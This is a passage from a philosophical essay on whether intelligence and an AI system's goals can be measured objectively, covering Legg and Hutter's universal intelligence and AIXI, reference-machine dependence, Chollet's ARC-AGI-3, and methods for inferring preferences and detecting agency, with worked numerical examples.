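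Some comparisons may have no factual answer, though. Programs A and B in the table each have a definite score on each task, but neither is better overall until somebody decides how much each task matters. If A had scored higher on both tasks, any positive weights would have put it ahead. The paperclip machine is better than people at almost everything, so most weightings would put it far above us. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that we could also count the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. Someone who gave that ability enough weight could rank the machine below an ordinary person while still expecting it to outperform people at everything else.

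## Definitions that try to leave the human judge out

Anyone who adds up scores on different tasks has to decide how much each task counts. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to take this decision away from people by deriving the weights from the theory of computation. They wanted a measure that would apply to humans, dogs, flies and chatbots, and they describe theirs as objective and "in no way anthropocentric".

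Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter began with definitions from psychologists and other experts, and condensed them into the claim that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". Human opinion therefore helped decide what their formula should capture, but that alone doesn't make the measure depend on a human judge, just as a thermometer reading doesn't depend on the sense of hot and cold that guided the first thermometer makers.

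### Universal intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's scheme, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, sees how they land, and wins a dollar if it was right. With fair coins it should always guess one head, which comes up half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

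The reward replaces instructions, because nobody can explain a task in words to a dog or to most machines. The goal in each environment is whatever that environment rewards. The agent's score there is its expected total reward, and Legg and Hutter include only environments where this total can't exceed 1.

They include every such environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones. An environment's complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on some chosen universal computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string, like Dennett's random dots, has high complexity. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight:

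Υ(agent) = Σ 2^(−K(environment)) × V(agent, environment)

V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, and the sum runs over all the environments.

Legg and Hutter defend these weights with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is best. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test should answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter conclude that using Occam's razor is part of being intelligent, so a test should reward it on average. A fair objection is that the way IQ tests are marked only shows what the testers expect. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

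A system can impress people and still score low on the measure. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that only records which actions have led to reward scores higher. Legg and Hutter don't know how well humans would score, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might not score far below them, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. Block's giant look-up table would get a high score if it performed well in enough environments, and Legg and Hutter are content with that.

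AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score. At each step it considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives the simpler ones a higher probability, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It therefore maximises expected utility, with total reward as the utility. An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward under the same weights, so no agent can beat AIXI. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K.

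Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations, so a perfect goal-maximiser is the most intelligent agent by construction. In an environment that gave a reward for every paperclip, AIXI would act like the paperclip machine, and the formula has no term for whether paperclips are worth making. Somebody who denies that such a machine is intelligent can reject the definition, so AIXI's top score gives her no reason to change her mind. Citing that score as evidence for the orthogonality thesis would be circular.

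Legg and Hutter accept that a reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the world, and that rewards for particular agents aren't built into the universe. They still make the reward part of the environment, because an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. Their measure sums over every computable reward scheme, so they don't have to decide which goals are worth testing, only how much each one counts.

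### Changing the reference machine

The weights depend on K, and K depends on the reference machine. Suppose there are just two environments. Agent P scores 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and agent Q scores 0.2 and 0.9. On machine A, the first environment takes a 1-bit program and the second takes a 5-bit program. On machine B, these lengths are swapped.

| Reference machine | Weight of first environment | Weight of second environment | P's total | Q's total |
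|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2⁻¹ = 0.5 | 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125 | 0.456 | 0.128 |
| B | 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125 | 2⁻¹ = 0.5 | 0.128 | 0.456 |

For example, P's total on machine A is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.03125 ≈ 0.456. P is more than three times as intelligent as Q on one machine and less than a third as intelligent on the other, although neither agent has changed.

The usual defence is that complexity is the same on every machine "up to a constant". *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this with the programming languages LISP and Python. A Python program can begin with a LISP interpreter and then run any LISP program, so the shortest Python program for a task is never longer than the shortest LISP program plus the interpreter. A 50,000-bit interpreter hardly matters for a file whose shortest program is a billion bits long.

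The additive constant matters a great deal for universal intelligence, because adding bits to K divides an environment's weight by a power of two. Fifty thousand extra bits would divide it by 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. Short programs also dominate the sum, and a fixed number of bits makes the most difference to them. In the table, K changes by at most 4 bits, so no weight changes by more than a factor of 16, yet the ranking still reverses.

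Mathematicians who work on complexity have good reason not to worry about the choice of machine because, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains, their theorems are true whichever universal machine they use. By that standard, "P is more intelligent than Q" isn't a result, because it is true on machine A and false on machine B. Legg and Hutter themselves noted in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

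### How far the score can move

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be about as large as the scale allows. For any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which a very short program describes a world that punishes disobedience. That world runs as usual while the agent obeys the rule, but gives no further reward once it disobeys. An AIXI built on this machine initially assigns that world a high probability, so it obeys unless it expects obedience to earn it almost nothing. While it obeys, that world looks exactly like one without the punishment, so AIXI never gets any evidence that disobeying is safe.

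If the rule is bad enough, this AIXI scores close to the minimum on the original measure. Leike and Hutter also get a low score by keeping AIXI the same and changing the measure. They give a weight of 0.999 to a world where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever, while any other first action leads to full reward for ever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also show that any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as you like if the measure is defined using a suitable machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

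The choice of reference machine matters less for prediction than for action. A system that uses the same simplicity weights to predict a sequence makes a limited number of mistakes on any reference machine, and changing the machine changes that limit only by a constant. The system's predictions don't affect the sequence, so the evidence corrects a bad starting point. But an agent's actions partly determine what evidence it sees, so AIXI may never explore enough to find out that it was wrong.

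Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does better than another in every computable environment. At the first point where two agents behave differently, there is an environment that rewards one agent's choice for ever and punishes the other's. So whenever one agent scores higher than another, some choice of machine reverses the order.

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to pick out the natural ones. In the most ambitious attempt, Markus Müller imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with moves more likely where one machine can easily simulate the other. If the process settled down, the machines it visited most often could count as natural, but it never does. Another idea is to admit only machines that need few extra bits to simulate a standard one. Somebody must still choose the standard, and this limit may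 not exclude much. The machine that makes AIXI obey a rule whenever the expected reward for obeying is above 0.001 needs only 10 extra bits to simulate the ordinary one. Later work often just picks a machine, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) does.

These proofs show what can happen when someone chooses a machine to distort the results. They don't show that choosing Python instead of LISP would rank a thermostat above a chimpanzee, and it probably wouldn't if the test used tasks that people recognise. But people design programming languages to make the programs they want easier to write. If "natural" means "like the languages we use", the choice of machine still depends on human interests. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the definition into a practical test, which requires choosing an actual language.

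### Bennett's repair

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett thinks the mistake is to ask how intelligent a program is by itself. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) he describes an agent's success as

f₃(f₂(f₁))

where f₁ is the software, f₂ is whatever interprets it, and f₃ is the world in which it succeeds or fails. If someone changes the interpreter, the same software may behave quite differently, so a claim about f₁ alone is subjective. Bennett calls the habit of treating software as a mind separate from its hardware "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body.

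Bennett's alternative describes the agent as part of the world. A fact is the set of states of the world in which it holds. Any physical system can represent only a limited number of facts, which Bennett calls its vocabulary. A task consists of some situations and the responses to them that count as correct, and a policy is a constraint on responses. When several policies fit all the examples a learner has seen, Legg and Hutter would favour the one with the shortest description, but Bennett favours the "weakest", the one that permits the most. Weakness depends on what a policy allows rather than on the length of its description, so Bennett doesn't need a reference machine to measure it.

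*Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) gives a formula that explains why weak policies should carry over better to new cases. Suppose ten possible responses haven't come up yet, and any combination of them is equally likely to be correct in the wider task. A policy that permits eight of them still works if all the correct ones are among those eight, and a policy that permits three works only if they are all among those three:

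2⁸ ÷ 2¹⁰ = 1/4

2³ ÷ 2¹⁰ = 1/128

In experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing weak policies rather than simple ones raised the rate of successful generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent. Bennett (2024) adds in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that without a limited vocabulary, every behaviour would have an equally short description. In his view, simplicity seems to help only because systems that have to use resources efficiently give simple forms to weak constraints.

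This removes the reference machine, and a system's vocabulary is arguably a fact about its body, so nobody has to choose it. But the calculation assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett argues that anything else would imply that the environment prefers some goals to others. Yet tasks can differ in probability without any such preference, as animals have to find water far more often than they have to avoid it. Equal probability also depends on how somebody lists the tasks. If "fetch water with the left hand" and "fetch water with the right hand" are separate entries, fetching water counts twice.

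*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) uses a comparison that needs no weights. One system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and at least one more. This is reasonable, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. For example, if completing a task means scoring at least 0.5, P completes only the task in the first of our two environments and Q only the task in the second, so neither is more adaptable than the other.

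Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, point out that Legg and Hutter's sum of an agent's performance across environments assumes that all environments belong on one scale, which pluralists about intelligence deny. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This works very well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A pluralist can accept as fact that the ant gets home in the desert and still reject a total score across environments. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further and say that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, much as the power to light a bulb belongs to a battery, wire and socket connected together.

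### Scoring predictions

A narrower measure may need fewer choices. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting and steering. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book, they argue that predictions can be scored objectively.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the sky is blue and a 20 per cent chance that it is grey. The most obvious way to score her is to pay her the probability she gave to whatever turns out to be true. If she says 80 and 20, her average score is

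0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term, but it is still right that this way of scoring rewards her for pretending to be certain. If she claims to be 100 per cent sure of blue, she scores 1 on eight days out of ten and averages 0.8.

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend the logarithm of the probability instead. The scores are then negative, and closer to zero is better:

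Says 80 and 20: 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ −0.72

Says 90 and 10: 0.8 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.79

If she claims to be certain that the sky is blue and it is grey even once, her score is minus infinity. She does best by reporting what she really thinks. Other scoring rules also reward honesty, but only the logarithm gives the same total however the questions are divided up. If she gives blue a probability of 0.8 and thinks that, if the sky is blue, there is a 0.5 chance that the ground is dry, she gives "blue and dry" a probability of 0.4. Scoring that as one question gives log₂ 0.4 ≈ −1.32. Scoring it as two gives −0.32 for blue and −1 for dry, which add up to the same total.

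Anyone who accepts those two requirements, human or not, has to accept the logarithmic rule. But the rule doesn't determine which questions to ask. A meteorologist may beat a football reporter on a list of fifty questions about rain and five about goals, and lose if the numbers are swapped. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that this matters less as forecasters improve, because there is only one reality to predict and good forecasters with the same information tend to converge on it. Two perfect forecasters would tie on every list, but for all others the choice of questions can still determine who wins, as the choice of environments did for P and Q.

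### Steering, measured in bits

Good forecasters agree more and more, but good steerers needn't end up anywhere near each other. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled. To measure how well someone steers, Yudkowsky proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) to ask how unlikely a random outcome would be to suit her as well as the one she got:

optimisation power = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good)

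Suppose there are 1,024 ways to lay out a factory, and the paperclip machine chooses the best one for making paperclips. Only 1 outcome in 1,024 is that good, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the machine has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. If it had chosen the fourth best, 4 outcomes in 1,024 would be at least as good. That is 1 in 256, and 2⁸ = 256, so it would have exerted 8 bits.

This resembles Desmond and Haslam's idea that people call a success intelligent when it surprises them, but the measure compares the success with a random draw rather than with what an observer expected. Yudkowsky thinks this difference explains why people sometimes judge machines unfairly. They give no credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, so they may call a program stupid even when its answer is far better than chance.

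The formula needs a ranking of outcomes. If someone who wanted staples had chosen the same layout, and it ranked 512th out of 1,024 for making staples, the choice would have been worth only 1 bit. The formula also needs a way of counting outcomes. Suppose a surveyor lists the best layout four times, once for each of four possible roof colours, and lists every other layout once. Four of the 1,027 entries now tie for best, so the same choice is worth about 8 bits.

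*Towards Measures of Optimisation* does the counting with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or does whatever it would do by default. Sometimes the facts settle which distribution to use. For example, if the factory's previous manager would certainly have chosen the best layout too, the machine has contributed 0 bits. But there are often several reasonable answers to what would have happened otherwise.

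A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that wealth and power also let people bring about unlikely things they want. Yudkowsky replied that he doesn't equate intelligence with the number of bits of optimization in one domain, and he defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". This definition distinguishes intelligence from wealth, but someone has to decide which domains count and which resources the agent must use efficiently.

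### A scale anchored to people

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who designs tests for AI, defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its priors (what it knows or can do at the outset), its experience and how hard it is to generalise to the new tasks. If two players start with similar knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten hours of practice and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Skill alone proves little, because a programmer can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training.

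Legg and Hutter don't count most kinds of efficiency as part of intelligence. They say a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But they accept that their measure rewards learning quickly from little data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet's formal version also uses Kolmogorov complexity (K), and Bennett calls it "highly subjective" for the same reason as Legg and Hutter's measure.

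Chollet differs from Legg and Hutter mainly in using humans as a reference point. He argues that any measure of intelligence applies to some range of tasks, so researchers who want general AI should compare it with humans and give both similar priors. The benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation that he co-founded, applies this approach in small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must work out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

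The games require only what psychologists call core knowledge, and the designers leave out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Players need to understand that objects persist, that some shapes are inside others and that things fall or bounce. They may also need to recognise that certain objects act with intent and pursue goals, as Heider and Simmel's students did when they saw a cardboard triangle as a bully. The designers therefore assume that players have a rudimentary theory of mind.

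They also leave out games that people can't solve. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim as tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". This is sensible for finding out what machines still lack, but it means people were bound to do well. A test of tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people would be just as easy to mark.

The score compares the number of actions a machine takes on each level with a baseline from human players. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), the penalty is quadratic, so a machine that takes 40 actions where the human baseline is 20 gets

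(20 ÷ 40)² = 0.25

The benchmark does not penalise thinking, so a machine could deliberate for a week before each move without losing a point. Its designers made what they call an "opinionated decision" to reduce time, computing power, data and risk to a count of actions.

Squaring the ratio can also change which machine scores higher. For example, two levels might count equally and each have a baseline of 20 actions. If one machine takes 20 actions on the first level and 100 on the second, and another takes 32 on each, the first machine scores higher with squaring (0.52 to 0.39) but lower with the plain ratio (0.60 to 0.625).

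In March 2026, when the benchmark was new, the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. The designers expect the gap between machines and people to change as AI improves, and expect to need new versions of the test. A machine's score may also depend on the software that connects it to the games, so Bennett's point about interpreters applies here too. If a model scores higher with software that its own developers wrote, the right score depends on whether that software is part of the agent.

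### Which of these choices are human

We can sort the choices in a measure of intelligence by asking which ones Martians who had never met a human could also make on principle. If they wanted forecasters to be honest and didn't want the result to depend on how they divided up the questions, they could discover the logarithmic score. They would also agree that an agent that does better in every tested environment does better overall.

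Martians would have no principle for choosing a reference machine, or for counting possible outcomes when the facts don't settle what would otherwise have happened. Two teams of them might choose differently without either being mistaken. When Leike and Hutter call universal intelligence "subjective", they mean that it depends on this kind of arbitrary choice. The score doesn't depend on whether anybody thinks the agent is intelligent, so their result doesn't support the view that intelligence is response-dependent. It also doesn't support the view that intelligence is a single quantity that exists independently of how we measure it.

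The priors, the baseline and the choice of solvable games in ARC-AGI-3 all come from human beings, so an alien species couldn't reproduce the test without studying us. But the test uses people as a standard of comparison, not as judges. Once the designers have fixed the baseline, anyone can count a machine's actions, and the count will be the same whatever observers think of the machine's intelligence.

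Horsepower has a similar history, since engineers once rated engines by comparing them with horses, but switching to watts doesn't change which of two engines is stronger. The human contribution to ARC-AGI-3 is more than a choice of unit, because replacing its human priors and human-solvable games with octopus priors and octopus-solvable games might well change which of two machines came out ahead.

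Yudkowsky wants to infer the ranking of outcomes in his measure from the agent's behaviour, rather than take it from people or pick it arbitrarily. The 10 bits in the factory are therefore a fact about the machine only if it is also a fact that the machine prefers paperclips.

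## Whether a system's goals exist apart from an interpreter

Suppose the paperclip machine's goal is to avoid making paperclips, but it plans so badly that it always does the opposite of what would serve that goal. It chose the best of 1,024 factory layouts for making clips. That layout is the worst for avoiding clips, so all 1,024 layouts serve the machine's goal at least as well, and log₂(1,024 ÷ 1,024) = 0. Yudkowsky's measure therefore gives the machine 10 bits if its goal is to make clips and 0 bits if its goal is to avoid them, though the factory is the same in both cases.

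If intelligence is defined as success at achieving goals, we have to know a system's goals before we can measure its intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure supplies a reward in each environment, but someone observing a working factory has to infer what it is for. People use theory of mind to make such inferences. If there is no other way to make them, the definition depends on an interpreter.

### Any behaviour maximises something

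A rock rolling down a hill is a perfect goal-maximiser if we may choose its goal. Let its utility be 1 if it follows exactly the path it does follow, and 0 otherwise. The rock then gets the highest possible score. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) add in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and that a rock can have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A utility function that gives every outcome zero fits any system, since all outcomes are then equally good.

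We therefore learn nothing about a system from being told only that it maximises a utility function. We could write down the rock's function only after watching it roll, so we can't use it to predict anything, much like the desire to stay put that Dennett imagined attributing to a lectern. The obvious remedy is to prefer simple goals. "Make paperclips" is far shorter than a list of everything the machine does, and it lets us predict what the machine will do next.

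### What an agent wants and how well it plans

Simplicity is not enough, however, if the agent may also be bad at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. The result is a policy π, a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation:

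p(R) = π

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so watching for longer could not help. The observer still has to work out the agent's reward function, R, and its planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy. For any reward function, there is some planner that yields the known policy.

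As described earlier, the machine could rebuild its factory, leave the old one running, or let engineers convert it to making staples.

| Option | Expected score if it wants clips | Expected score if it wants to avoid clips |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild | 1,840 | −1,840 |
| Leave running | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Convert to staples | 0 | 0 |

The machine rebuilds. A competent agent that wants clips would do this, because 1,840 is the highest number in its column. It is also what an agent would do if it wanted to avoid clips and always picked its worst option, because −1,840 is the lowest number in its column. The two agents would also make the same choice in every other case. Preferring the simpler description can't separate them, since the second needs only two extra minus signs.

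Other odd descriptions are simpler still. In one, the agent wants nothing and follows the policy regardless. In another, the agent wants to do exactly what the policy prescribes and does so perfectly, which would mean that anyone who loses a chess game wanted to lose it in just that way. Both are barely longer than a description of the policy itself. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour also generate the policy, so no description can be much shorter than these.

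Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a human would be longer. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number sways what somebody will pay for wine, and why the effect is larger for chocolate. They don't prove this, and they concede that someone could design a computer language in which the sensible account was a single symbol. But a much weaker claim is enough to show that simplicity doesn't reliably pick out the sensible account.

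One might object that an agent which always picks the worst of three options isn't incompetent in the ordinary sense, because it has to rank them correctly to do so. A real bungler would sometimes avoid clips by accident. This is a good reply to the reversed description, because the machine can tell which option makes the most clips on either reading. It doesn't answer the description on which the machine wants nothing, since an agent that only follows a rule doesn't have to rank anything.

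The competing descriptions of the machine's goals make the same predictions, so safety inspectors could ignore the difference between them. The difference would matter to someone who wanted to help the machine, because one description implies that she should give it more steel and the other implies that she should shut it down.

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. Theory of mind therefore adds assumptions to the evidence, but this doesn't make its conclusions arbitrary. The flat image on a retina also fits countless three-dimensional scenes, and people see only one because their visual system makes assumptions. Those assumptions are usually right, as people can check by touching what they see. If our assumptions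 about goals are similar, there should be some way to check them too.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, begin with a more basic question, which is whether a system has goals at all. They compare two kinds of description. A device description says which output follows which input, and an agent description says what the system is trying to achieve and assumes that it mostly picks the best action for that. If both kinds are equally likely at the outset, Bayes's rule gives

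P(agent) = P(record if agent) ÷ [P(record if agent) + P(record if device)]

where the record is everything the system has been seen to do.

For a toy example, take a thermostat that controls a heater. The device description is "switch on when the room is below 20 degrees", and the agent description is "do whatever brings the room closer to 20 degrees". Let each be wrong one time in ten. If the thermostat does what both predict at ten readings in a row, each description gives the record a probability of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349:

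P(agent) = 0.349 ÷ (0.349 + 0.349) = 0.5

Orseau and colleagues therefore say the thermostat is on a "knife edge". Someone who started 90 per cent sure it was an agent would still be 90 per cent sure.

Now suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler. At three more readings the room is too cold, and each time the thermostat switches on and makes it colder. The device description gives this a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729 and the agent description gives it 0.1³ = 0.001. The earlier readings cancel out, so

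P(agent) = 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.729) ≈ 0.0014

This assumes that an agent would know about the swap. An agent that believed it was still controlling a heater would also have switched on, so adding that belief to the agent description returns the probability to 0.5. The method allows for agents with mistaken beliefs, but someone has to decide which beliefs to consider.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle moved in circles, the method strongly favoured describing it as a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. In another run, it headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. For the same moves, the method favoured the agent description if that description allowed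 the goal to change, and strongly favoured the device description if it didn't.

The calculation depends on assumptions about where the system ends, what its inputs and outputs are, which goals and devices are candidates, and how likely each one is beforehand. It also has only two categories, agent and device, so it gave a triangle moving at random a 92 per cent chance of being a device. Orseau and colleagues describe a more general version that includes every goal and device a computer could represent and gives more weight to those with short programs. But this version requires a reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. It also limits how strongly any record of behaviour can support classifying a system as an agent, because a device's program can include a planner.

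In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) start with a physical system and a decision problem in which some facts are hidden. They check whether the system's internal states behave like rational beliefs about those facts and whether its outputs are the best ones given those beliefs. The check has a definite answer, but only after someone has supplied the decision problem.

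### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any agent that wanted to, but it isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't do anything different if the pipe were wider.

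In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's chances of getting it are

Going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If experimenters start putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, these numbers swap. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials and changes direction is an agent. The paperclip machine would also count as an agent, provided it stopped rebuilding factories once it learned that rebuilding reduced output.

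Experimenters can also find out which of the mouse's goals is final. The mouse will adapt if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If it no longer adapts when the cheese is equally likely to appear wherever it ends up, it cared about its position only as a means to cheese. This experiment reveals more than simply observing the mouse, because a final goal and a means to it can look the same in ordinary behaviour.

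By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it won't adapt if the heater becomes a cooler. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Similarly, a program that stops learning after training generally isn't an agent, but the training process is.

Kenton and colleagues also assume that the system can learn about each change and that it then makes the best choice for its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann say that behaviour can't justify this second kind of assumption. A mouse that hated cheese and always chose its worst option would also follow the cheese from side to side. The experiment can therefore show that the mouse's behaviour is organised around cheese, but not that the mouse likes it.

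The result also depends on which variables the experimenters include. If they record the mouse's position but not the cheese, position will look like the final goal. If a person and a robot share a goal, the procedure counts them as a single agent.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. They measure how much better a possible goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. Since the system may be only partly successful, they assume that it behaves as randomly as possible while achieving the goal as often as it actually does.

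Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Using natural logarithms,

Predicting from the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Guessing: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

The mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

A mouse that avoided the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues say they are measuring how unlikely it is that the result was an accident, and that anyone who wants to distinguish pursuit from avoidance can add a minus sign. On this measure, the paperclip machine is equally goal-directed whether we interpret it as pursuing paperclips or avoiding them. The measure avoids the reversed reading by not distinguishing between the two, which is reasonable if we want to know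 how strongly the machine steers.

The measure deals with the rock by restricting what a goal can be about. Any consistent behaviour would get the maximum score for a goal about the system's own actions, so researchers should choose goals about effects on its surroundings. A system scores zero for anything it can't affect. But MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score is "highly dependent" on the variables chosen. A system devoted to something nobody thought to measure may score close to zero, so they treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than evidence that there is none.

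### The argument that agency depends on a frame

Abel and colleagues think these choices can't be eliminated. They start from a common account of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

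For the boundary between a system and its surroundings, Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. This is true, but it is the weakest of the four arguments, because a person and a person with a stick are two different systems, and each might have goals or lack them as a matter of fact. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say their case doesn't depend on the boundary alone.

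"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" argues that whether a system is the source of its action depends on which causes we include. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its fall, whereas a bird is the source of its wingbeats. The paper cites Kenton and colleagues' finding that the choice of variables can determine whether an agent is found at all. It also argues that every system has trivial goals, so we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.

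Adaptivity is the ability to change one's behaviour in response to what happens. A program that always gives the same answer to the same input adapts if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if adapting requires a change in the rule that links inputs to outputs. This looks like William James's example of the dispute over whether a man goes round a squirrel, which turns on two meanings of "go round". The program adapts in the first sense but not in the second, and neither fact depends on a frame.

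The argument about goals is the most serious, but it may be overstated. Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle "arbitrary", yet they leave open whether some frames are better than others, perhaps because they predict more. A choice can be necessary without every option being equally good. Abel and colleagues also say they don't yet have a formal definition of a frame or a proof.

Some critics reject the conclusion outright. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that it would make agency a property of perspective rather than of the system, which is mostly what Abel and colleagues believe. The paper proposes instead that only systems with the highest of three kinds of information processing can be agents. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that if an outside agent has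 to draw a system's boundary, another agent must draw that agent's boundary, and so on in a regress. This is a problem only if frames have to come from agents, and Abel and colleagues mention statistical ways of defining a boundary that hold whether or not anyone applies them.

### Looking inside

Apart from Biehl and Virgo's, these methods rely mainly on what a system does or would do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derived limits on how well such evidence can predict what an agent will do in new surroundings, even if we know it acts on an internal model of the world. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also concerns only behaviour. Two systems with the same policy can work differently inside, so their internal workings might show which description is right.

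In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes. They trained a small network to reconstruct the model's representation of each square's contents from its internal activity. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong for the real maze were right for the reconstructed one. These mistakes seem to result from false beliefs about the maze rather than from not trying to reach the goal.

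This is the distinction that behaviour alone couldn't provide, but the evidence for it is still weak. There were only four possible moves, so some would have fitted the reconstructed maze by luck. The model's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the reconstructed one, and Arghal and colleagues couldn't reliably change them by editing the model's internal activity. When they put a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards it. We could say that the model was distracted or that it wanted the key a little, and its behaviour doesn't show which description is right.

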